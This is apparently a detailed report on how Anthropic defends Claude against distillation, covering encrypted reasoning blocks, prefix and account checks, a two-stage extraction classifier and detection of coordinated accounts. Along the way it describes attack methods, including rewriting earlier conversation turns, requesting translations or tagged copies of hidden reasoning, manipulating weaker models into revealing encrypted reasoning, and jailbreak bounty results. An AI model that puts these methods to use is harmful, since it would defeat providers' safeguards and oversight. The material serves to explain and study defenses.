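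Anthropic had run related tests before August that covered more subjects. In its risk report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in coding, offensive cybersecurity or biology. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were about 1,300 times that number. The tests also involved a second defense, for the remarks a model writes between tool calls, such as why it is about to open a file. These remarks resemble reasoning, but customers can see them, so the small model Haiku 4.5 replaces any that are 50 to 500 tokens long with shorter paraphrases.

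Anthropic trained pretrained models on transcripts from real use and found that the defenses clearly reduced the gains in coding and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic described the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

### Further training after distillation

After distillation, a laboratory usually trains the student model further with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues argue that nearly all tests of distillation defenses, including those in Anthropic's risk report, measure the student too early, before this further training.

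Their main experiment used an open teacher, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, so that they could see its full reasoning. Another model summarized that reasoning, describing each step and its key results but leaving out the full derivations. The researchers then gave the summaries and answers to a weak "expander", a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and asked it to write out plausible reasoning in full. In the problem about multiples, the expander would have the answer, 51, and the method, which involves removing numbers that belong to both groups. Filling in 50, 33 and 16 from there is much easier than solving the problem unaided.

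One student, also a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, learned from the original reasoning, and another learned from the reconstruction. Right after distillation, the student trained on the reconstruction did worse. After reinforcement learning, the two scored essentially the same on the harder math tests, and both did better than a student that had skipped distillation. The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, using the summaries those models' APIs return, and again found similar performance with reconstructed and full reasoning.

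The reconstruction can differ from what the teacher wrote as long as it helps the student solve a hard problem occasionally, because reinforcement learning can then make success more frequent. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Over 64 attempts, a student that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving the problem at least once, and one that succeeds 4% of the time has a 93% chance. Both will usually produce a correct solution for training to reinforce, which a student that never succeeds can't do. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had already questioned the related assumption that reasoning must make sense to people to be good training material.

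Javaheri and colleagues also tested antidistillation sampling, a defense that alters the teacher's text to harm any student trained on it, but also makes the teacher's own answers worse. At settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30% in relative terms, the student's disadvantage almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. It persisted only at a setting that cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, which would make the model impossible to sell.

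An OpenAI result seems to show the opposite. The company's post *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, has a section on protecting exact reasoning for the sake of cybersecurity. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes the experiment behind that section but gives no scores. OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security work, and those with exact reasoning outperformed those with high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

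Both results can be right. OpenAI used only "lightweight" reinforcement learning, and O'Shei describes no attempt to expand the summaries first. The subjects also differed, and a summary of a math solution may contain most of what a student needs, while a summary of a long security investigation could omit dozens of small decisions. OpenAI's tasks are closer to what Chinese laboratories have been harvesting. The Oxford-led group trained its students more as a well-equipped laboratory would, but it tested only math and no student with more than 3 billion parameters.

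Summaries therefore seem to increase the computing power distillers need rather than stop them. The expander takes little computing power to run, but reinforcement learning takes a lot, because the student has to generate enormous numbers of its own attempts. Interconnects notes that another model's text cannot replace these. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, so having to make gains this way is a real burden. But they need reinforcement learning to build a leading model anyway, and Interconnects judges them to be very good at it.

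Distillers can avoid even that extra work if they get the full text of the reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues needed this text for their comparison. They extracted it from Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini by passing each model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model of the same family and manipulating the weaker model into writing it out. Google had already blocked the method for Gemini.

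## How preserved thinking limits the reuse of reasoning

Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning but still sends it to customers, because the API doesn't store conversations between requests. To continue a conversation, the customer's program has to send back the whole history, including the system prompt, descriptions of any tools Claude can use, the user's messages, Claude's replies and the thinking blocks. Claude rereads this history before writing each reply and doesn't know about anything the program leaves out.

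According to Willison, researchers showed in August 2026 that encrypted reasoning from several companies worked outside the conversation and model that produced it, which let outsiders recover the hidden text. These attacks stopped working after the companies received the researchers' report.

Anthropic calls its limits on returned thinking blocks "preserved thinking". The API now checks which model wrote a block and whether the conversation before it has changed. For some models, it also checks which account the block came from. Anthropic says it added these limits because rewriting the earlier part of a conversation is a "common and publicly documented technique" in distillation campaigns and could get Claude to print the reasoning that the encryption hides. Its explanation does not name the August study.

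### What the customer holds

According to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, the readable part of a thinking block contains at most a summary written by a different model. On Opus 4.7 and nearly every model Anthropic has released since, that part is empty unless the customer requests the summary. When the customer sends the block back, the server decrypts its signature to recover the original reasoning and adds that reasoning to Claude's prompt. The server ignores any text the customer has added to an empty summary field, and it rejects the request if anyone has shortened or altered the signature.

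Suppose a developer asks Claude why some of a shop's invoices are one cent off. In its reasoning, Claude might consider currency conversion and then the order of discounts before finding that the program rounds the tax on each line instead of on the total. The visible answer may mention only the tax. When the developer asks for a repair, the returned reasoning saves Claude from investigating currency conversion again.

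The reasoning matters even more when Claude uses tools. Claude pauses partway through a reply so that the customer's program can open a file or run a test, then continues when it receives the result. Anthropic requires the program to return the thinking blocks during such a reply, but only recommends returning them between complete replies.

Anthropic stores traffic from the Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, but some customers use other models, including Opus 5.5, under agreements that Anthropic will not retain their data. An encrypted block lets Claude continue these customers' conversations without a stored copy of the reasoning, whereas giving them a reference number would require Anthropic to keep the reasoning on its own servers.

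Encryption hides the reasoning from the customer but not from Claude. A distiller who can't read an encrypted block can still give it to a model that can, along with other text of the distiller's choosing. Preserved thinking restricts what that other text can be.

### Which models can read a block

Each Claude model can use reasoning only from certain other models. The API compares the model that wrote a block of reasoning with the model named in the new request. If the combination isn't allowed, the API drops the block for that request and doesn't charge for it. The customer gets no error, and Claude answers from the visible part of the conversation.

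The table lists the rules for Anthropic's own API. Each Mythos model follows the same rules as the Fable model with the same number, and the two can read each other's blocks.

| Reasoning written by | Fable 5.2 can read it | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Fable 5.1 or Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opus 5.5 or Opus 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
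| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and older | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reasoning from the recent models can generally move to a stronger model but not to a weaker one. Fable 5.1 is an exception, since it can't read reasoning blocks from Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. Release order doesn't explain this, because Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Opus 5.5, which, like the other two, came out after it. Some cloud platforms that sell Claude allow fewer of these transfers than Anthropic's own API.

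Anthropic says the restriction is meant to limit the transfer of reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. Without it, a distiller could collect reasoning blocks from Fable and then look for the Claude model that was easiest to persuade to reveal them. Under the current rules, only another Fable or Mythos model can read those blocks.

The restriction also holds when a refusal causes the switch to another model. Anthropic's safety classifiers sometimes refuse a request to Fable 5.2, and the customer can have Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answer it instead. Neither substitute can read Fable 5.2's reasoning, so provoking a refusal won't pass that reasoning to an older model.

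The rule does not protect the models in the last row of the table, which include the two that Alibaba targeted, Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A distiller willing to use an older teacher can move that model's reasoning freely between models, though other defenses may keep a model from revealing what it reads. The rule also always allows a distiller to send a block back to the model that wrote it.

Dropping a block silently, instead of returning an error, accommodates honest customers, who change models all the time. Many programs send hard questions to an expensive model and easy ones to a cheap model within the same conversation, and an error at every change would break them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a customer who turns on an optional setting still gets a list of the dropped blocks, with a code that shows whether the model or the account was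 the cause.

### Whether the earlier conversation has changed

The second restriction applies to the prefix, which is everything before a thinking block: the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages. When a program sends a block back, the API checks that the prefix is the same as when Claude wrote the block. The check does not cover anything after the block, so a conversation can keep growing as long as the program only adds to the end.

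Ordinary software can fail this check even when nobody is trying to copy Claude. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists the usual causes. A program may edit, reorder or delete a message, rebuild the system prompt for each request, or add a reminder for one turn and then remove it. It may also save space by replacing older messages with a summary while keeping the recent ones and their reasoning word for word. Customers who use Claude through Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to do anything because those products manage the history for them.

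Anthropic has not published how the comparison works. One standard way would be a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text, which changes completely if even one character of the text changes. The API could store the prefix's fingerprint inside the encrypted block, recompute it when the block returns, and compare the two. A single fingerprint would show only that something had changed, but Anthropic's error message can identify the system prompt, the tool list or the first message that differs. The API therefore probably keeps separate fingerprints for different parts of the conversation, or something equivalent.

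The order of the blocks also matters. A customer can leave out the reasoning from earlier turns, but cannot remove a block from between two others and keep both. This prevents a distiller from assembling a new train of thought from pieces of reasoning at different points in a conversation.

If a block fails, the API by default rejects the whole request with a 400 error, the standard web code for a request the server can't accept as written. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* gives the message, which states the position of the first failing block and says that it is bound to a different conversation. Resending the same request produces the same error. The customer can instead tell the API to drop the failing blocks and continue. Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary measure, because Claude may have to repeat its reasoning and so write many more tokens. A permanent fix can require rewriting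 the software that manages the conversation.

Neither outcome gives a distiller the reasoning. The error returns no reply. With the other setting, Claude replies, but the reasoning is no longer in its context. If the distiller asks for a copy, Claude might refuse or make up something plausible, as language models often do when they lack the requested information. An invented copy could still contain useful text, but it wouldn't be a record of how Claude solved the problem.

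#### Which models and accounts the check covers

Whether the prefix check applies depends on the model that receives the request and the age of the account. Anthropic set the cutoff for new accounts at 00:00 UTC on 31 August 2026. It started with new accounts because it found that distillation was most concentrated among them. The same cutoff applies to business accounts on the cloud platforms.

| Model receiving the request | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
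|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Check applies | Check applies |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Check applies | Check does not apply |
| Fable 5, Opus 5 and earlier models | No check | No check |

The exemption leaves a gap for the models in the middle row. A distiller with an account from July can rewrite the start of a conversation on Opus 5.5 and still have Claude read the reasoning that follows. Such accounts became more valuable after the change, and nobody can create more. Anthropic may still be watching for edits on the exempt accounts, since it says the API's report on a request can list blocks it let through as well as blocks it dropped.

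Anthropic has tightened the rule with newer releases. In September, it told developers in *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* that Mythos 5.1 did not run the check. Its current documentation lists Mythos 5.1 among the models that do, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have no exemption for older accounts. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a fifth less than Fable 5.1, which gives customers with older accounts a reason to move to the model with the stricter rule.

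Fable 5.2 is also stricter about changes to tools. Some customers use the MCP connector to let Claude use tools on another company's server, and that company can add or remove tools between requests. The API ignores such a change if the reasoning came from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. If it came from Fable 5.2, the API treats the new list of tools as an edit unless the customer fixed the list in advance.

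A distiller can't avoid the prefix check on reasoning from Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 by taking a block to an older model, because only models that run the check can read those blocks. Reasoning from Opus 5 and Fable 5 doesn't have this protection, because each model can read its own blocks and doesn't check the prefix. Both were still being sold when Anthropic announced its results in October, and both are much stronger than the models whose reasoning Alibaba wanted.

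### One conversation, request by request

The table below returns to the developer with the invoices, assuming they opened their account in September 2026. S is the original system prompt, T is a changed one, U is a message from the developer, R is a thinking block and A is a visible answer.

| Request | Model | What the program sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fable 5.1 | S, U1 | Claude returns R1 and A1 |
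| 2 | Fable 5.1 | S, U1, R1, A1, U2 | Claude reads R1 and returns R2 and A2 |
| 3 | Fable 5.1 | T, U1, R1, A1, U2, R2, A2, U3 | The API returns a 400 error |
| 4 | Opus 5.5 | S, U1, R1, A1, U2, R2, A2, U3 | The API drops R1 and R2, and Claude returns R3 and A3 |
| 5 | Fable 5.1 | S, U1, R1, A1, U2, R2, A2, U3, R3, A3, U4 | Claude reads R1, R2 and R3 |

In the first request, the developer asks why the totals are wrong. In its reasoning, R1, Claude rules out currency conversion and concludes that the tax is the cause. The program stores R1 but cannot read it.

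In the second request, the user asks Claude to repair the code. The API checks S and U1, which come before R1, and finds both unchanged. A1 and U2 come after R1, so they don't affect the check. The API decrypts R1, and Claude goes straight to the tax calculation.

Before the third request, the developer adds an instruction to the system prompt to write code comments in German, which changes the prompt from S to T. The system prompt comes before everything else, so the change invalidates both R1 and R2. The error gives the position of R1 as `messages.1.content.0`, which is the first part of the second message because counting starts at zero.

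The developer could keep T and have the API drop the two blocks. Claude would then see the earlier questions and answers but not its own reasoning. The program would also have to keep using this setting for the rest of the conversation, because R1 and R2 will never match T. A simpler option is to restore S and ask for German comments in the new message, U3, which leaves the beginning of the conversation unchanged.

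The developer then sends the corrected request to Opus 5.5, which costs 40% as much as Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Fable, so the API leaves out R1 and R2. Opus 5.5 still has the repaired code from A2 and can translate the comments without knowing how Fable found the error. With a harder request, it might have had to repeat some of the investigation.

The program returns to Fable 5.1 for the fifth request. It has kept the full history, so Fable can read R1 and R2 again. Fable can also read R3, because reasoning may move from Opus 5.5 up to Fable 5.1. R3 passes the prefix check even though Opus 5.5 did not receive R1 and R2 when it wrote R3, because Anthropic does not count a block that the API dropped as a change to the conversation. If the program had deleted R1 and R2 when it switched models, Fable could not have read them again.

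The third request would have succeeded with an account created before 31 August, and Claude would have read R1 and R2 under a system prompt that was absent when it wrote them. This is harmless when the new prompt asks for German comments, but a distiller would use the new prompt to ask for something else. The request would fail on Fable 5.2 regardless of the account's age.

The two restrictions also differ in whether they cause an error. The API drops blocks that the receiving model can't read, and blocks dropped for this reason never trigger the 400 response. The developer would not have received an error if they had sent T to Opus 5.5 along with Fable's blocks.

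### Which account the reasoning came from

When Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, it tied the model's reasoning to the organization that requested it. The same now applies to Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. If another account sends a block of this reasoning to the API, the API drops the block and answers the request without it, as it does when a block is sent to the wrong model. Older accounts are not exempt.

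OpenAI has a similar restriction but handles failure differently. In the forum thread *Codex App*, a user of OpenAI's programming tool describes switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key mid-session. OpenAI rejected the next request because the encrypted content belonged to a different organization, and the user could not resume the conversation. With Claude, the user would have lost the reasoning after the same change but could have continued the session.

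An account means the customer's organization on Anthropic's own API, the AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and the Google Cloud project on the version of Claude that Google manages. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organization, so two departments of one company can usually share reasoning. A distiller could in principle link its accounts too, but that would show Anthropic that they belong together, which proxy networks try hard to hide.

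Anthropic gives privacy as one reason for the restriction. Reasoning can repeat a password or a customer's name from earlier in the conversation, and nobody can tell by inspecting the encrypted block. Someone who posts a transcript online to ask for help could reveal these details without knowing it. For the same reason, Anthropic tells customers who delete a secret from a conversation to delete every thinking block after the secret first appeared.

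The other reason for the restriction is to hinder distillation. If Anthropic bans an account, the distiller still has the transcripts it collected, but the encrypted reasoning in them stops working. Without the restriction, the distiller could send that reasoning back through a new account. The restriction also lowers the market value of transcripts. A laboratory that buys them from data vendors, as SenseTime did, can't use any encrypted reasoning they contain from Sonnet 5.5 or Fable 5.2, because it doesn't control the accounts that produced it.

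If a proxy network sends turns of one conversation through different accounts, Claude loses its earlier reasoning at each change. The network can avoid this by keeping each conversation on one account, but then a long programming session puts all its traffic on that account, which makes the activity easier to notice.

The limits are looser for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, whose blocks still work in any account and on other cloud platforms. However, the API can leave out a block if the account that produced it is "no longer in good standing". This exception applies to requests to Opus 5, the 5.5 models, and all Fable and Mythos models. It affects only transcripts from accounts that Anthropic has already caught.

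These restrictions don't affect the readable part of a transcript. A distiller can train on the questions, answers, code and any summaries, or expand the summaries as Javaheri and colleagues did, without sending them back. Preserved thinking protects the exact text of the reasoning, so its value depends on how much that text adds to what customers can already see.

A distiller can also follow all the rules by staying on one account, using the model that wrote the reasoning and changing nothing earlier in the conversation. The API will then decrypt every block and Claude will read it, so the distiller can add a new message asking Claude to write the reasoning out. The prefix check does not cover new messages, so Anthropic needs another way to recognize and stop that request.

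## How the two-stage classifier blocks requests for hidden reasoning

Anthropic uses a classifier to block requests for Claude's hidden reasoning. This is harder than checking returned thinking blocks, which only requires testing whether two pieces of data match. The classifier has to identify what a customer is asking for, and many honest requests look a lot like the ones it should block.

### What counts as an extraction attempt

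Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* defines the forbidden request, "reasoning extraction", as asking Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning in the text of its response. Customers may still ask for a short explanation of an answer, the evidence behind it, or a summary of what Claude did. They can also turn on summarized reasoning.

If the developer with the faulty invoices asks why the totals were wrong, Claude can answer that the program rounds the tax on each line and point to the code. This explanation leaves out the time Claude spent on currency conversion, which was a dead end. A distiller wants Claude's original reasoning word for word, including that dead end.

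Many requests fall between these two. Developers have long told language models to work through a problem in writing before answering, because this often improves the answer. Some have the model put this reasoning in a labelled section of the response, so that a program can remove it or a colleague can check it. Anthropic lists such sections among the common causes of a refusal. The instruction to include one may be in an old system prompt or a tool description, and the person who gets the refusal may not know it is there.

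Distillers also disguise their requests for hidden reasoning. According to 许, the classifier has blocked attempts to have Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags. A simple filter that looks for copied text would miss a translation, but a student model can still learn from one.

Anthropic has a separate refusal category for requests that could help develop competing AI models. SenseTime's use of Claude to write a distillation pipeline probably belongs there, since it involved requests for training software rather than hidden reasoning.

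When the classifier blocks a request before Claude starts writing, the API returns a response with no text, a refusal code and the name of the category. This response does not count as an error, so a customer's error monitoring will miss it. For some categories, Anthropic recommends another Claude model that can answer. For reasoning extraction, it recommends none and tells customers to change the prompt.

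Classifiers can also stop Claude partway through an answer, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Anthropic tells customers to discard the partial answer. A distiller could keep it, but incomplete reasoning was poor training data in the web-agent experiments.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Anthropic published a two-stage design called Constitutional Classifiers++. It is meant to stop people from using jailbreaks to get Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, not to block requests for hidden reasoning.

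Both 许 and Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) report that the distillation classifier has two stages. Neither reports that Anthropic said it is built like Constitutional Classifiers++, and the developer documentation does not describe its construction. The published design of Constitutional Classifiers++ is a good guide to how such a system can work, but the distillation classifier may differ. It may not use a probe of Claude's activations, since Anthropic has also built a two-stage system from two separate language models.

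The name comes from the way Anthropic trains these classifiers. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. A language model then generates many artificial examples from the constitution. A constitution for reasoning extraction could allow requests to explain an answer but block requests to copy out the reasoning behind it.

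The first generation, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for Claude's output. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

Because the two classifiers read input and output separately, attackers could also get past them by breaking a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having Claude disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads Claude's answer alongside the request while the answer is being written. In tests by people trying to break the system, this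 cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by more than half, but it needed 50% more computing power than the pair.

Checking both the request and the answer should matter even more for detecting reasoning extraction. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whatever the question was, but a paragraph about rounding tax is harmless in itself. A classifier needs the request or the original reasoning to distinguish an explanation from a copy of that reasoning. Anthropic's servers have both the request and the reasoning, so a program could measure how much of the reasoning reappears in an answer. Neither 许 nor Radar Digital mentions such a check.

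### From the probe to the stronger classifier

Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reduced the cost by screening all traffic with a probe, a very small classifier that reuses numbers Claude has already computed. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. With ψₜ for the activations at token t, W for the weights and b for a constant, the calculation is

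zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

p(harmful | text up to token t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

The total z is called a logit. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and higher logits mean higher probabilities.

The probe is hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those too. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged the logits over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

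The probe takes almost no compute to run. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, a version of Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The final score combines both opinions:

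z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The combination works better than either one alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose a system of the same design screened for reasoning extraction and blocked any exchange with a final logit above 0. A teacher asks Claude to grade an essay and explain the grade. Because the request asks for an explanation, the probe gives it a logit of 1.0 (73%), which is high enough to escalate. The stronger classifier identifies it as an ordinary question and gives −3.0 (5%). The final logit is −0.8 (31%), so the teacher gets an answer. For a real attempt to copy the reasoning, the stronger classifier might give 2.0. The final logit would then be 1.45 (81%), and the system would block the request.

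Anthropic ran the weapons version on Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month, from 1 December 2025, to measure what it would refuse. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so over 99% of the escalated requests would still get an answer. The probe can escalate requests on weak evidence because it doesn't refuse any on its own.

However, the stronger classifier only checks attempts that the probe escalates, so it can't stop the ones the probe misses. If the probe escalated 95% of attempts and the stronger classifier stopped 95% of those, the system would stop about 90% of all attempts.

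Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the weapons safeguards. The table shows how much computation each version uses, as a percentage of the first version's, and the number of serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts to break the system.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
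| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and Haiku 4.5 combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing required when it guards Opus 4. It also says refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the original 2025 system to 0.05%. The version of the first-generation system in the table refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that version is about 32%. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the pair of language models before it, and the probe's main advantage over that pair was that it needed much less computing power.

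### How robust the distillation classifier is

Anthropic claims that the distillation classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. 许 also reports that the classifier comes close to the level of the safeguards that keep Claude from helping with biological weapons, presumably meaning that it is almost as hard to get around.

Anthropic tested the weapons safeguards by red-teaming, or having people deliberately try to break them. Participants in a bounty program looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight. An attack worked on a question if it drew out at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

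Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. That is a strong result, but the exact rate is uncertain because chance could easily have produced no such vulnerabilities or two. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier system made of two language models, with considerable effort and automated tools. A laboratory that wants Claude's reasoning probably resembles those experts more than a typical bounty hunter.

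Neither 许 nor Radar Digital reports a similar test of the distillation classifier, with hours of effort, number of attempts or successful attacks, so the comparison with the bioweapons safeguards relies on Anthropic's own account. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all its new protections.

Results from one kind of test might not carry over to the other, because a person seeking a weapon may need only one good set of answers, while a distiller needs thousands of transcripts. Anthropic's risk report uses roughly 10,000 as its threshold for a successful attack. If the classifier caught 90% of attempts at random, a distiller would need about 100,000 attempts to collect that many, or about a million if it caught 99%. But classifiers don't fail at random. A distiller who found wording that usually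 worked could reuse it until Anthropic noticed, and would need far fewer attempts.

Disguising a request may also do less damage to a distiller's results than to a weapons attacker's. The elaborate disguises that got past the first-generation weapons safeguards made Claude worse at its task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. With reasoning extraction, Claude has already solved the problem before the distiller asks for the reasoning, so a disguise can't make the original reasoning worse, though it might make the copy less accurate.

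The classifier protects the five models that 许 lists, from Sonnet 5.5 up to Fable 5.1. Anthropic's developer documentation also includes Haiku 5.5 among the models whose safety classifiers can refuse requests, but does not specify which classifiers each model has. Neither list includes Opus 4.6 or 4.7, the models whose reasoning Alibaba mainly wanted. Anthropic runs some classifiers on all models since Claude 4, but the documentation does not specify whether the older models' classifiers check for reasoning extraction.

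### How often a block is correct

A false-positive rate below 0.1% means that the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. The share of blocks that are correct could be lower than 99.9%, because it also depends on how many requests for hidden reasoning the classifier catches and how common those requests are.

Neither 许 nor Radar Digital gives the share of attempts that the classifier catches. The false-positive rate alone doesn't show how well it works, since a classifier that never blocked anything would have a rate of zero. Anthropic researchers published both figures for another detector four days after the October announcement. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 assessed the safety of each conversation after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that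 a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. This figure may overstate the share of misuse caught, because it leaves out any misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

Suppose Claude receives 10 million requests, 1,000 of which are extraction attempts, and the classifier catches 90% of the attempts with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would block 900 extraction attempts, but also about 10,000 legitimate requests. Only about 8% of the blocked requests would be extraction attempts.

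With a for the share of requests that are attempts, c for the share of attempts caught and f for the false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

c × a / (c × a + f × (1 − a))

The next table keeps c at 90% and f at 0.1% and changes only the number of attempts.

| Attempts among 10 million requests | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
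| 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 9,000 | 99% |

The number of correct blocks grows with the number of attempts to get hidden reasoning, while the number of wrong blocks barely changes. The two are equal when about one request in 900 is such an attempt.

Outsiders don't know which row is most accurate. Alibaba alone reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, so attempts may have been much more common than one in 10,000, although many of those exchanges may not have asked for hidden reasoning. The actual false-positive rate could also be well below 0.1%. At 0.01%, the share of blocks that are correct would rise from 8% to 47% in the first row. If distillers give up because of the safeguards, that share will fall, since there will be fewer correct blocks and about as many mistaken ones.

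The share of requests that are distillation attempts also varies between groups of customers. Anthropic says distillation is most concentrated among new accounts. If one in 100 requests from new accounts were an attempt, 90% of the blocks there would be correct. That figure would fall to 8% for long-standing business customers if only one in 10,000 of their requests were an attempt.

The classifier's false-positive rate depends on what Anthropic counts as a false positive. An honest developer whose program asks Claude to write out its full reasoning for later checking is making the kind of request that the rule forbids. If Anthropic counts that block as correct, the rate leaves out some of the people whose work the classifier interrupts. If it counts only blocks of distillers as correct, it has to identify the distillers, which is hard when they share proxy networks with thousands of other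 customers.

The classifier's mistakes also tend to repeat. A program that sends the same system prompt with every request may have all its requests blocked, while most other programs have none blocked. An average of 0.1% could mean that every customer has one request in a thousand wrongly blocked, or that one customer in a thousand has every request blocked. A long series of blocks on one account is therefore weaker evidence of distillation than it appears. Anthropic still tightens usage limits on accounts that keep triggering the classifier and charges them for the blocked requests.

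## How Anthropic acts against accounts and proxy networks

A distiller can spread its requests over thousands of accounts so that no single account gets a long series of blocks. Anthropic therefore looks for groups of accounts that work together and bans them. It also limits and charges for repeated attempts to get Claude's reasoning, which makes distillation harder even for distillers it hasn't identified.

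### Recognizing coordinated accounts

By February, Anthropic had built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems that search API traffic for patterns typical of distillation. It hasn't explained how they work, and the details would help distillers avoid detection. But it has named several signs that revealed campaigns. The table adds some innocent reasons why accounts might show the same signs.

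| Sign | Why a distiller's accounts share it | Who else might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | One operator pays for many accounts | Departments of one company |
| Servers and IP addresses | Requests leave through the same proxy | Students on one campus |
| Synchronized timing | One program hands out the requests | Businesses that run jobs at midnight |
| Nearly identical prompts | One script writes them | Customers of the same coding tool |
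| Many requests about one narrow skill | Training needs many examples of it | A company with a single product |

Several weak signs together can make a strong case. One standard way to combine them is to multiply odds, though Anthropic may use something else. If a sign is k times as common among accounts with the same operator as among unrelated accounts, finding it multiplies the odds of a common operator by k:

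odds after = odds before × k₁ × k₂ × k₃

Suppose the odds that two new accounts have the same operator start at 1 to 10,000, and each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its k. Nearly identical prompts, with a k of 200, would raise the odds to 1 to 50, or about 2%. Synchronized timing, with a k of 50, would then make the odds even. If the accounts also used virtual cards from the same small issuer, with a k of 10, the odds would become 10 to 1, or about 91%.

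This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, which they often aren't. Two unrelated programmers who use the same coding tool in the same time zone will send similar prompts at similar hours. Even a correct match shows only that two accounts share an operator, which could be an ordinary business. Anthropic still has to work out from the requests what that operator is doing.

Distillers can also make their accounts look different. In the campaign Anthropic reported in February, Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic said this variety made it harder to recognize the accounts as one operation.

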